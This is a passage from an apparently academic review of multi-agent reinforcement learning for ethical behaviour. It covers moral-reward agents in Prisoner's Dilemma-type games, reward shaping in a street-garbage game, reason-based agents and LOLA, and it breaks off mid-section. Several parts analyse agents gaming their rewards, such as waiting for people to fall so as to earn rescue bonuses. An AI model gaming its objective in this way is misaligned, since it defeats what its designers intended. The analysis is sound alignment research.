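Tennant and colleagues attribute these milder results to the players' motives, since fear is not a motive to defect in Chicken and greed is not one in the Stag Hunt. But these moral partners cooperated in every run, so the selfish agent had a single best response in each game. In Chicken it should always have defected, yet it cooperated in over 40% of runs. Its best response in the Stag Hunt was to cooperate, and it earned one point less per round when it exploited its partner.

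A better explanation is that the selfish agent had not finished learning. In both games, cooperating and defecting earn the same against a random partner, so, like the equality agent, it learned nothing useful in the early rounds. When Tennant and colleagues paired it with a program that cooperated from the first round, it found its best response in both games, exploiting the program in Chicken and cooperating with it in the Stag Hunt. With longer training, the selfish agent would probably exploit the moral agents more in Chicken and less in the Stag Hunt. The paper reports longer runs only for the equality agent, so this is untested.

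The selfish agent's results with other partners were also mixed. In Chicken, two selfish agents cooperated in 21% of runs, and no pairing with a selfish agent ended in mutual defection in more than a quarter of runs. In the Stag Hunt, two selfish agents defected against each other in 36% of runs. Two equality agents defected against each other in 40% of runs in Chicken and 48% in the Stag Hunt, so even in these games, caring only about equality did not prevent mutual defection, the worst outcome.

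Selfish agents sometimes missed their best response in the Prisoner's Dilemma as well. Against a fixed Tit for Tat program, the selfish agent defected in every run, although always cooperating would have earned it more, as it would against Grim.

Exploration also affects whether agents learn to cooperate. In another test, agents of the same type played each other, choosing a random action 5% of the time throughout. Pairs of deontological agents and pairs of kindness agents still learned to cooperate. Utilitarian pairs ended up in each of the four possible outcomes about equally often, even though cooperating is always better for them. Tennant and colleagues found that these agents got stuck on whatever they learned in the first few rounds. All of the utilitarian rewards are positive and all estimates start at 0, so whichever action an agent tries first immediately looks better than the other.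 Deontological and kindness agents avoid this problem because defecting earns them either a penalty or nothing.

### Choosing partners in a mixed population

Agents that can choose their partners might avoid exploitation by choosing each other. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tested this with populations of 16 agents. The game was again a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1.

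The populations contained nine types of agent. Five came from the earlier paper: selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness. The other four had moral rewards turned upside down:

- The anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimise the two players' total payoff.
- The malicious deontological agent receives 5 for defecting against a partner whose last action was to cooperate.
- The inequality agent receives more the more unequal the payoffs are.
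- The aggression agent receives 5 for every defection.

Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type. In every episode, each agent saw the latest action of each of the other 15, picked a partner and played one round with it. The partner could not refuse, so a popular agent might play many rounds in an episode. Each agent had two small neural networks, one for picking a partner and one for picking an action after seeing the partner's latest action. Both networks learned from the agent's own reward, moral or selfish. Training lasted 30,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

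Cooperation was highest, at around 70%, in the two populations where either utilitarian or kindness agents were in the majority. This mostly reflects the makeup of those populations. In each, ten of the 16 agents (62.5%) were utilitarian, deontological or kindness agents, all of which learned to cooperate nearly all the time. The population with a deontological majority also had ten such agents, and its cooperation rate settled at 60%. Cooperation was lowest where anti-utilitarian agents were in the majority.

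The deontological agents learned to cooperate very early, while the utilitarian ones took about 13,000 episodes to settle. The kindness agents defected increasingly often for a time, which is strange because their reward always favours cooperating. Tennant and colleagues suggest that defecting made an agent more likely to be chosen at that stage, but the kindness reward does not depend on being chosen. The discount factor of 0.99 may be a better explanation. Cooperating forever is worth 500 to a kindness agent, and a single defection lowers this by 5, or 1%, so a small error in the network's estimates could hide the difference.

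### Why deontological agents chose defectors

An earlier experiment showed that partner selection can lead a population of only selfish agents to cooperate, because every agent prefers a cooperative partner and a defector risks being left out. When the population includes moral agents, not all agents prefer cooperative partners. Where deontological agents were the majority, they mostly avoided each other and picked anti-utilitarian and aggression agents, which then exploited them.

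Deontological agents make this choice because their reward penalises them only for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time. They therefore risk no penalty with a defector. With a cooperator, some risk always remains because agents act at random in 5% of rounds. Half of those random actions are defections, so even a perfectly trained deontological agent loses 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 a round on average with a reliable cooperator. Its reward does not include the game reward, which would favour the cooperator by 3 points to 0.

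The deontological agents cooperated with these partners even though their norm allowed them to defect, which would have earned them 1 point instead of 0. Since the same network handles both situations, learning not to defect against cooperators may also have lowered its estimate of the value of defecting against defectors, but the study does not test this.

The deontological agents earned the least of all the types in the game, but their moral reward, which they were trained on, was high, especially when they were in the majority. Tennant and colleagues describe the behaviour as self-sabotaging and warn that a narrowly defined norm can harm the whole population by rewarding its worst members. The anti-utilitarian and aggression agents earned especially high game rewards in this population. The anti-utilitarian agent still preferred to play with the aggression agent, because the deontological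 agents' cooperation thwarted its attempts to keep the total payoff low.

Other agents' preferences also followed from their rewards. Malicious deontological agents preferred cooperative victims, so where they were the majority, the most popular partners were deontological and kindness agents. Where selfish agents were the majority, they often chose utilitarian and inequality agents as well as the obvious victims. Most other types picked selfish agents about as often as they picked any other type, even though selfish agents defected frequently. Partner selection punishes defectors only if enough agents avoid them, and most of these moral rewards give agents little reason to do so.

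### What made selfish agents cooperate

In most populations, the selfish agents learned to defect nearly all the time. In the population with a utilitarian majority, the single selfish agent cooperated more at first, but its cooperation rate fell to 10% in the second half of training. Selfish agents cooperated most among equality agents, close to 40% of the time.

Tennant and colleagues infer that the selfish agent cooperated about 40% of the time because the equality agents did. That can't be the whole explanation, because a selfish agent in this game gains 1 by defecting whether or not its partner cooperates, so the partner's cooperation rate gives it no reason to cooperate. The selfish agent's own choice must have affected how others treated it later.

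Equality agents may have provided that connection. They do best by matching their partner, but they know only its latest action. If they expect it to repeat that action, they should copy it, which amounts to playing Tit for Tat with the whole population. A selfish agent that cooperates now would then meet more cooperation in its next games. Utilitarian and kindness agents cooperate regardless, so a selfish agent among them loses nothing by defecting. This is a conjecture, since the study does not report separately how equality agents responded to cooperators and to defectors.

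If it is right, the type that did most to improve the selfish agent's behaviour was also one of the less cooperative moral types. The equality majority had the most equal payoffs of any population, but mutual defection produced those equal payoffs as often as mutual cooperation did. Its equality score, which is 1 when both players always earn the same, never exceeded 0.7.

### How well the rewards fit the theories

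Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very simplified versions of ethical systems, and they present the 2023 paper as a starting point. Some of the simplification comes from the games. Utilitarian and kindness agents behaved identically because cooperating raises the total payoff in all three games, whatever the partner does. Changing one payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma would make them behave differently. If a lone cooperator lost 1 point instead of gaining 1, the pair would get 3 points in total from one-sided cooperation and 4 from mutual defection. A utilitarian agent should then defect against a defector, while a kindness agent should still cooperate.

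The games also leave out everyone except the two players. If two sellers fixed prices, a utilitarian would consider the customers too, but the utilitarian reward would add up only the sellers' profits. The kindness reward has a similar weakness, because the agent receives it for whichever action the designer has labelled cooperation.

The deontological reward is further from its theory. The paper cites Kant for the theory but takes the norm of conditional cooperation from research on human behaviour. More basically, duties are usually understood as limits on what one may do, whereas this reward only gives an agent penalties to minimise. An agent can do that by avoiding anyone to whom it owes something. The deontological agents essentially learned to do this by dealing only with defectors, whom the norm let them defect against, and few people would call that dutiful. A small positive reward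 for keeping the norm with a cooperator might have prevented it.

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) criticise the field more broadly from the standpoint of virtue ethics. They argue that rule-based methods work badly in ambiguous or changing situations and do not build lasting habits. They also argue that reward-based methods usually compress several values into one number, which hides the conflicts between them and encourages agents to game the measure. They see a virtue as a disposition that persists when the agent's partners, incentives or circumstances change.

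The mixed agent is a good example of the compression they describe. Toward a defector, its two actions score as follows:

| | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.4 | 1 |
| Defect | 1 | 0 |

Neither action is better on both counts, so this is a real moral conflict. Setting the weight $\beta$ = 0.5 resolves it in favour of kindness before training starts, and the agent's total reward of 0.7 or 0.5 no longer shows the conflict. Ghasemi and Crowley recommend multi-objective learning, which keeps the scores separate and is used to find policies that no other policy beats on every objective. Both actions would meet that criterion here.

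The agent still has to choose one of them, and this is the best reply to the objection. Any rule for choosing has to rank the two actions somehow, even if a person applies it after training. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge the difficulty and ask whether agents can avoid reducing ethics to a single number at all. One of the methods they favour does not avoid it. It trains an agent to maximise

$$J=\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda L,$$

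where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the expected reward, $L$ measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from a template of virtuous behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. Someone still has to pick $\lambda$, just as Tennant and colleagues had to pick $\beta$. Reporting the separate scores would make the choice visible, which is a more modest improvement but a useful one.

Crude rewards also have the advantage that their flaws are easy to find. Anyone can see that the equality agent is indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection by filling in a four-cell table, and can trace the deontological agents' preference for defectors to a single line of their formula. A richer model of fairness or duty might have similar flaws that are much harder to find.

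The demand for stable dispositions is easier to test. Ghasemi and Crowley propose giving a trained agent new partners, or changing its incentives, and measuring how much of its good behaviour remains. Changing partners would not be a fair test of all these agents. A kindness agent should pass easily, since its reward doesn't depend on what its partner does. An equality agent trained among cooperators would start defecting when it met defectors, and so fail, but treating defectors differently from cooperators is not obviously a lack of virtue.

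Changing the game's payoffs would also be too easy a test for the kindness agent, because its reward does not depend on them. A harder test would remove the moral reward after training and let the agent keep learning from the game reward. Its Q-table contains only estimates of future reward, which would gradually adjust to the new reward. A former kindness agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that always cooperates should eventually learn to defect.

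## The public civility game: changing rewards so that ethical behaviour pays

Tennant and colleagues trained their moral agents on moral rewards alone. Most agents that people want to build also have a task, such as getting somewhere quickly, and doing it ethically may slow them down. In *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) added moral rewards to the game reward and worked out how large the moral rewards must be before unethical behaviour no longer earns more total reward than ethical behaviour.

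### Norms, praise and the dilemma

In the public civility game, two agents walking to work find garbage in their way on the street. The moral value at stake is civility, defined through norms and ratings of actions.

A norm consists of a condition, an action that it forbids, permits or requires under that condition, and a penalty $p$ for breaking it. The street has one norm. If an agent has garbage in front of it and the other agent is nearby, it must not throw the garbage at the other agent.

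Norms cover only the minimum. Philosophers also recognise supererogatory acts, which are good but not a duty. To include these, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a function $E$ that rates each action under each condition. The rating is positive for praiseworthy actions, negative for blameworthy ones and 0 for the rest. For example, putting garbage from the street in a wastebasket has a positive rating.

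Adding the value to a Markov game gives agent $i$ the reward

$$R^i=R^i_0+R^i_N+R^i_E.$$

Here $R^i_0$ is the game reward and $R^i_N$ is minus the total penalty for the norms the agent breaks. $R^i_E$ is the rating of the agent's action if that rating is positive, and 0 otherwise. An agent is therefore penalised for breaking a norm, but not for a blameworthy act that is permitted.

A policy is ethically aligned if it never incurs a penalty and earns as much return from $R_E$ as any policy could with the same partners. Let $\Pi_v$ be the set of joint policies in which every agent is ethically aligned with the value $v$, and let $\Pi_*$ be the set of Nash equilibria of the original game, without moral rewards. The game is a sequential moral dilemma with respect to $v$ if

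$$\Pi_v\neq\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad\Pi_*\not\subseteq\Pi_v.$$

This means that all the agents can behave ethically at once, but in at least one equilibrium some agent does not.

Philosophers generally use "moral dilemma" for a clash between two duties, but here the clash is between ethics and self-interest. If norms conflict such that every available action breaks one, $\Pi_v$ is empty and the game does not qualify.

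### The street and its payoffs

The street is a small grid, and each agent can reach its goal in three steps if nothing is in the way. One piece of garbage starts in a random cell. At each step an agent moves forward, left or right, or pushes garbage that is directly in front of it in one of those directions. The agent gets a reward of 20 for reaching its goal, −1 for every other step and a further −3 if the garbage hits it. The discount factor is 0.7, so a reward three steps away keeps 34% of its value.

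Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compared an ethical policy, which pushes the garbage to the nearest wastebasket, with an unethical one, which shoves it out of the way as fast as possible. The table gives the expected return from the game reward, averaged over the garbage's starting positions. The left agent's return is listed first.

| | Right agent ethical | Right agent unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Left agent ethical | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
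| Left agent unethical | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

An agent that switches from ethical to unethical gains 1.08 whatever the other agent does. Being unethical is therefore the best response to either policy, and the table's only equilibrium is for both agents to be unethical. So far this looks like the Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed (6.38 is above 5.30) and fear (5.45 is above 4.37).

Two ethical agents earn 5.30 each, while two unethical agents earn 5.45 each. The game therefore fails the condition that R must exceed P, so it is not a social dilemma. Even if two unethical agents agreed to be civil and trusted each other completely, each would lose 0.15 in game reward by keeping the agreement. An agent that switches from unethical to ethical behaviour alone loses 1.08.

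The payoffs also show that concern for the other agent's reward would not solve the problem. When one agent turns unethical, it gains 1.08 and the other loses 0.93, so their combined return rises by 0.15. The utilitarian agent of Tennant and colleagues, which maximises the sum of both players' game rewards, would therefore throw the garbage. The case for civility has to rest on something else, such as a duty not to hurt people or the interests of others who use the street. Neither agent is rewarded for a clean street, and the garbage comes back in the next episode whatever they do.

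### How large the moral rewards must be

The solution is to choose penalties and bonuses so that every equilibrium of the new game is ethical. The theorem of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues requires that whenever an agent's policy is unethical, some ethical policy would earn that agent more against the same partners. An unethical policy is then never a best response, so no equilibrium can contain one. A finite Markov game always has at least one equilibrium, so an ethical equilibrium must exist.

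Checking this against every possible combination of policies would take too long. They replace it with a stricter condition that needs only one comparison per agent:

$$\min_{\pi^{-i}}V^i_{\langle BR^i_v(\pi^{-i}),\,\pi^{-i}\rangle}(s_0)\;>\;\max_{\rho^i\notin\Pi^i_v,\;\rho^{-i}}V^i_{\langle\rho^i,\,\rho^{-i}\rangle}(s_0).$$

$V^i$ is agent $i$'s return in the new game, including moral rewards, and $s_0$ is the starting state. On the left, the other agents follow policies $\pi^{-i}$, and agent $i$ plays its best ethical reply, $BR^i_v(\pi^{-i})$. The minimum is taken over the other agents' policies, so it gives the return with the partners who make this reply least rewarding. On the right, agent $i$ follows an unethical policy $\rho^i$ with the partners who make that policy most rewarding. The inequality requires an ethical agent's return in the worst case to be higher than an unethical agent's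 return in the best case.

In the street game, the worst case for an ethical agent is an unethical partner (4.37) and the best case for an unethical agent is an ethical partner (6.38). Suppose that being ethical brings an agent $B$ more in discounted moral rewards than being unethical does. The condition then requires

$$4.37+B>6.38,$$

so $B$ must be above 2.01. This is nearly twice as much as necessary. Against the same partner, an unethical agent is only ever 1.08 ahead, so any $B$ above 1.08 would already make the ethical policy the better of the two. The extra margin is the price of the simpler check.

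Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set both the penalty for throwing garbage at the other agent and the bonus for using a wastebasket to 10. They state that these values satisfy the inequality but don't show the calculation. They estimate that an ethical agent gets the bonus in about half of all episodes, so it is worth 5 on average before discounting. If the garbage reaches the basket on the third step, discounting reduces this to 5 × 0.49 = 2.45, which satisfies the inequality even without the penalties that an unethical agent incurs. If it takes until the fourth step, the bonus is worth only 1.7, and the inequality holds only if the penalties make up the difference.

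A harder comparison is with an agent that obeys the norm but doesn't use the wastebasket. The definition counts this agent as unethical, but it receives no penalty, so the bonus alone has to outweigh the time it saves. The payoff table doesn't include this policy.

### What the agents learned

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners in three versions of the game. The unethical version had only the game reward, the regimented version added the penalty, and the ethical version added both the penalty and the bonus. They ran each version 300 times, with 3,000 training episodes followed by 1,000 test episodes.

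| Version | Steps to reach the goal | Episodes with an agent hurt | Garbage in a wastebasket | Garbage pushed aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 3.68 | 63% | 13% | 13% |
| Regimented | 4.05 | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| Ethical | 4.08 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The penalty alone ended the violence and also left the street much cleaner, although it didn't target littering. Instead of throwing the garbage at each other, agents waited and then pushed it off the path, and half of the time it landed in a wastebasket. With the bonus added, they used the wastebasket every time and took only 0.03 more steps on average, which is well within the reported variation, so nearly all of the delay comes from the norm against throwing garbage at others.

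These figures also suggest that how much the pair loses by behaving ethically depends on how impatient the agents are. Ethical agents take 0.40 more steps than unethical ones, which lowers each agent's undiscounted reward by 0.40. But when both are unethical, somebody gets hurt in 63% of episodes. At 3 points per injury, shared between two agents, each loses about 0.95 on average. Without discounting, two ethical agents would therefore each be about half a point better off than two unethical ones. R would exceed P, and if an agent still gained by throwing garbage, the street would be much closer to an ordinary social dilemma. With a discount factor of 0.7, reaching the goal later reduces the agents' discounted reward more than the injuries do.

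The definition allows for this because it concerns the returns that agents actually maximise. But it means that the same street, with the same norm and bonus, can be a purely moral problem for impatient agents and a cooperation problem for patient ones.

The theorem establishes that the equilibria are ethical, but it doesn't guarantee that independent learners will reach one. The street is an easy case because the ethical policy gives each agent the highest reward whatever its partner does, so neither has to wait for the other to improve.

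### Whose rewards are they?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call this a structural solution because it changes the payoffs of the game. They also describe the agents in the ethical version as having internalised civility, which sounds more like a change of motives. A Q-learner receives its reward as a single number at each step, so a fine from the city council and a feeling of guilt would have the same effect on it.

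Rodríguez Soto's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023), treats changing the rewards as a kind of mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested participants produce the outcome the designer wants. He puts the burden on the environment's designer rather than on each agent's developer. A designer who controls the training of every agent, as in a simulation, can add the rewards directly. If the agents belong to different companies, somebody needs the power to fine them and the money to pay the bonuses.

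The bonuses also make it easy to misread a chart of total reward. Agents reached about 21 per episode in the ethical version and about 15 in the unethical version. About 5 of the 21 points are the bonus that the designers added, so most of the difference comes from the bonus and is not evidence that civility made the agents better off in the original game.

### Finding the smallest weight that works

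A penalty and bonus of 10 were a guess that turned out to be large enough. In later work, the researchers looked for the smallest moral rewards that would do. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, split the task in two. The designer first writes down the moral rewards separately from the game reward, using 1 for a praiseworthy act and −1 for breaking a norm. An algorithm then finds a weight $w$ such that an agent maximising

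$$R_0+w(R_N+R_E)$$

will behave ethically and, among the ethical policies, choose the one with the highest game return.

They tested this on a version of the street where only the left agent learns and the right agent hesitates at random. Three policies matter:

| Policy | Game return | Moral return | Best when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage away at once | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
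| Obeys the norm only | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Takes the garbage to the wastebasket | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The total return of each policy is a straight line in $w$. At $w=0$ the first policy is far ahead, but it has the lowest moral return, so its line slopes downwards. The third policy has the steepest upward slope and must eventually overtake the others. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute all the policies that are best for at least one positive weight, which is called the convex hull. They then need only the two with the highest moral returns. These two lines cross where

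$$0.59+0.24w=1.43+0.12w,$$

which gives $w=7$. Any larger weight works, and they use 7.1.

The table also shows the effect of setting the weight too low. With a weight of 5, the agent still throws garbage at its neighbour, because the penalty is smaller than the loss from the delay. With a weight of 6, it obeys the norm but ignores the bonus.

Discounting is why the required weight is so high. The bonus of 1 arrives on the fifth step, when it is worth only $0.7^4=0.24$. The fall in game return from 4.67 to 0.59 corresponds to a delay of just two steps, since each step of delay takes 30% off the value of the final 20 points. An agent with a higher discount factor would probably need a much smaller bonus.

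### Several learning agents

With more than one learner, the right weight for one agent may depend on what the others do. The inequality in the 2020 paper does not fully support its conclusion that high enough rewards can solve any sequential moral dilemma. Suppose that either of two agents could put the garbage in the basket for a bonus of $b$. Dawdling counts as unethical because it earns less praise than possible. In the worst case for an ethical agent, the other agent always gets there first and the ethical agent earns no bonus. In the best case for a dawdling agent, nobody else touches the garbage and it collects the bonus one step late, when it is worth $0.7b$. Raising $b$ widens the gap between these two cases, so no bonus satisfies the inequality, even though prompt action may still be the best response to every partner.

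Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, accept that a suitable weight does not exist for every game. They prove that one exists if each agent has a policy with two properties. Whatever the others do, it must earn the most moral reward of all policies, and it must earn the most game reward of all ethical policies. They compute the weight one agent at a time:

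1. Find each agent's best ethical policy.
2. Fix the other agents to their ethical policies, so that only one agent is left to choose.
3. Find the smallest weight that makes this agent behave ethically, as in the single-agent case.
4. Repeat for every agent and use a weight slightly above the largest.

On the street, with a penalty and bonus of 10, the left agent needed a weight of 0.49 and the right agent 0.70. The right agent needed more because its goal is one cell nearer, so a delay reduces its discounted return more. With a weight of 0.71 for both, two independent Q-learners learned to take the garbage to a wastebasket, which reduced each agent's undiscounted game reward by about 6%.

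Step 2 assumes that an agent is hardest to motivate when everyone else already behaves ethically. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind cases such as a child drowning in a pond, where one rescuer is enough and the others need not help. The assumption fails in a dilemma driven by fear. Suppose cooperation is the praiseworthy act in a Stag Hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. An agent with a cooperative partner already earns more by cooperating, so the procedure would return a weight close to zero. But mutual defection would remain an equilibrium until the bonus for cooperating exceeded 1.

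The Stag Hunt doesn't refute their theorem, because the assumption is one of its explicit conditions. But a designer has to know in advance that the game meets the conditions, and the researchers describe testing for the required kind of equilibrium as an open problem.

### Paying for good deeds

A bonus for fixing a problem can give agents a reason to create it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate that an agent can earn 17 points per episode on a clean street, and about 25 when there is garbage in front of it and a wastebasket on its side of the street. The agents in this game can only push garbage, but if they could also drop it, they would have a reason to litter and then clean up. A penalty for leaving garbage on the street would avoid this, but it would also turn a good deed into a duty, and the moral value was supposed to distinguish between them.

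The definition of an ethical policy makes that distinction less clear, because it requires the agent to earn as much praise as possible. Under this definition, an agent that never harms anyone and does many good deeds, but could have done one more, is not ethically aligned. In 2022 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledged that this may seem too restrictive, but defended it as necessary for their guarantees.

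*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) reports experiments that show some of these effects. A robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It may collide with people and push them into the river, and others fall in by themselves and drown unless the robot pulls them out. Dargasz applied the weight algorithm to this environment, with a penalty of 1 for pushing someone in and a bonus for rescues.

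In 1,000 test episodes, the agent trained with these rewards delivered every package, pushed nobody, and rescued the person in all 874 episodes in which someone fell in. It had learned where a person was going to fall, and it waited there for the accident before delivering the package. Waiting is sensible if the agent cannot prevent the fall, but the reward would encourage waiting even if a warning could have prevented it, since only a rescue earns the bonus.

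In another version of this world, an agent standing next to its destination walked around it, because delivering the package would have ended the episode before the agent could earn the bonus for a rescue elsewhere. Dargasz attributes this to the way the training episodes ended rather than to the weighting method, and a world where deliveries continued would remove the problem. Still, the algorithm guarantees good behaviour only in the environment it is given, with whatever quirks that environment has.

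### Reasons instead of weights

Dargasz built an alternative that keeps duties separate from deliveries instead of scoring both on one scale. The agent has rules that link facts to obligations: if someone is in the water, rescue them; if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off. A ranking settles conflicts between the rules. The agent learns both the rules and the ranking from a moral judge, which tells it after a mistake what it should have done and why. In the experiments the judge was a simple program, but Dargasz intends the role for people.

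Separate neural networks then carry out the obligations. One delivers packages, and another takes over when someone needs rescuing. A third predicts which moves would push somebody off the bridge, and the agent blocks those moves unless a higher-ranking duty requires them.

The reason-based agent also delivered all its packages, and it carried out a rescue in each of the 631 episodes in which someone fell in. It pushed people off the bridge in 44 episodes. In all of them the two duties conflicted, and the judge had taught it to put rescue first. The reward-based agent had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time, but the reason-based agent doesn't weigh consequences, so it couldn't use that knowledge. It carried out fewer rescues than the reward-based agent because it often finished its delivery, which ended the episode, before anyone fell in.

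On these results alone, the weighted rewards look better. Their disadvantages appeared when Dargasz changed the world:

- Starting from one fixed position, the agent needed a weight of 0.53. To guarantee ethical behaviour from every possible position, the weight rose to 3.56. The hardest case was an agent one step from its destination that had to turn back for a rescue.
- When the dangerous spot moved from the shore to a bridge, the required weight changed from 1.95 to 2.2. The agent trained on the old map carried out a rescue in only 61 of 791 episodes on the new one.
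- On a 9 × 9 map with three bridges and four people, the algorithm had not found a weight when it reached the two-hour time limit.

The reason-based agent coped with the larger map. It also failed at first when the dangerous spot moved, but Dargasz had to retrain only its rescue network. Its rules still applied, because a person in the water is a reason for a rescue wherever they fell in.

Dargasz adds that the formal guarantees hold only where each action has only one possible result. However, the theorem of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues covers any finite environment, and their test included a neighbour that moved at random. The restriction probably comes from the code that Dargasz adapted and from the need to estimate unknown probabilities. Designers still face a similar limit, because a guarantee based on estimates may fail if the estimates are wrong.

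Both approaches still require someone to specify the value. A designer lists the norms and praiseworthy acts for weighted rewards, while a judge supplies reasons case by case. Mistakes are easier to see with reasons because the agent can display the rule it is following. Both of Dargasz's agents also put ethics strictly first. If someone is stuck in the water but in no danger, either agent goes straight to them, although most people would probably accept a short detour to drop off the package first.

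### Penalties in larger worlds

Researchers have recently tried moral penalties in single-agent worlds far too large for them to calculate an exact weight. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They set a penalty of 10 for each violation and gave no bonuses. In their main test, a violation meant killing a harmless animal.

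Without penalties, the agent scored 37.1 and killed at least one animal in 95% of episodes. Singh and colleagues compared several training methods, including the kind of linear weighting that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use. All of them could bring violations close to zero, but doing so lowered the score by about 16%. The agent could grow plants for food instead of killing animals, but this evidently took time.

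The methods differed when the aim was to allow at most one killing per episode. A linear weight cannot express such a limit, because the second killing costs exactly as much as the first. Singh and colleagues compared agents with similar average scores:

| Training method | Average score | Episodes with more than one killing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear weight | 35.3 | 13.8% |
| Penalty adjusted until the average meets the limit | 34.3 | 1.3% |
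| Score counts only while the episode stays within the limit | 34.2 | 0.4% |

This is a good reason to look at the worst episodes as well as the average, since a careful episode doesn't bring back an animal killed in another. Relying on the average is less of a problem in the street game, where the aim is no violations at all. The weight in the table took 1 point off the agent's reward for each killing, but a killing gained it about 2.5 points. As in the street game, the penalty was too low, and the larger weights nearly eliminated killing.

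Another test by Singh and colleagues shows how hard it can be to write down a norm. They wanted the agent to use force only in defence, so they counted killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away as a violation. But an agent also breaks this rule if it kills a distant archer that is shooting at it. The researchers acknowledge that the rule measures distance rather than threat. A larger penalty would only make the agent follow the wrong rule more strictly.

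*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in situations where avoiding one harm may mean causing another. Its 98 small grid worlds are variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer people. The agent earns its ordinary reward by reaching a goal. A separate moral score, from 0 to 1, combines several ranked norms, weighted so unequally that a small improvement on a higher norm outweighs all the lower norms combined. In one example with two norms, the weights are 200 and 1.

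In the standard version with a lever, with results ranked by the harm done, an agent trained only to reach its goal scored 0.04. A random agent scored 0.30, presumably because it sometimes pulls the lever. An agent whose reward was reduced by the moral cost of its actions scored 0.94. This simple method had the highest score in every scenario reported, ahead of two algorithms designed to keep costs below a limit, one of which scored 0.02 in the lever test. The simple method scored 0.79 in a more complicated lever scenario.

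These results support penalising unethical behaviour, though Rosen and colleagues set the size of the penalties by hand and prove nothing about the outcome. Their ranking of norms also covers cases that the definition of a sequential moral dilemma excludes. If one norm forbids pushing a person and another forbids letting five people die, every policy may incur a penalty, in which case none is ethically aligned. A ranking still determines which norm to follow, provided that one matters more than the other. Rosen and colleagues concede that a strict ranking cannot represent two norms of equal force.

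## Training against varied opponents: self-interested agents that learn to reciprocate

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma without adding social or moral rewards. The agents maximise their own payoffs, but they learn to cooperate because they train against a wide variety of partners. The experiment builds on earlier attempts to make agents account for each other's learning, which a plain Q-learner does not do.

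### Anticipating how a partner will learn

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method known as LOLA, in which an agent predicts its partner's next learning step and tries to influence it. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If mutual defection pays 0, mutual cooperation pays 1 each, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. The incentives are the same as with the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2, because only a constant differs. (The published payoffs differ by a constant too, and the results below are adjusted to match.)

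Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let $V^1$ and $V^2$ be their expected returns. An independent learner, which Foerster and colleagues call a naive learner, changes $\theta^1$ in the direction that raises $V^1$ fastest and treats $\theta^2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead maximises the return it expects after its partner's next step:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

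Here $\nabla$ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and $\eta$ is the size of the partner's step. With $\delta$ as the agent's own step size, the update is approximately

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

The term with $\delta$ alone is ordinary learning. The $\delta\eta$ term multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner's policy by how strongly the agent can steer the partner's learning towards that change.

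A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. The agent cooperates with probability $q$ after the partner cooperates, and never after the partner defects. The agent then cooperates in a share $qy$ of rounds, and the average payoffs are

$$V^1=2y-qy,\qquad V^2=2qy-y.$$

Raising $q$ only costs an independent learner reward, so it lowers $q$. Once $q$ is below 1/2, the partner loses by cooperating and learns to stop. For a LOLA agent, a higher $q$ also makes the partner's next step, $\eta(2q-1)$, more cooperative. Its change in $q$ is proportional to

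$$-y+2\eta(2-q).$$

At $q=y=0.5$ this equals $-0.5+3\eta$, so the agent learns to return cooperation more often if $\eta$ is above 1/6.

In 50 training runs of the full game, pairs of LOLA agents earned 0.94 per round on average and mostly learned Tit for Tat. Pairs of naive learners earned 0.02. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two methods with each other. The table gives the average payoff of the agent named on the left:

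| | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| LOLA agent | 0.72 | 0.96 |

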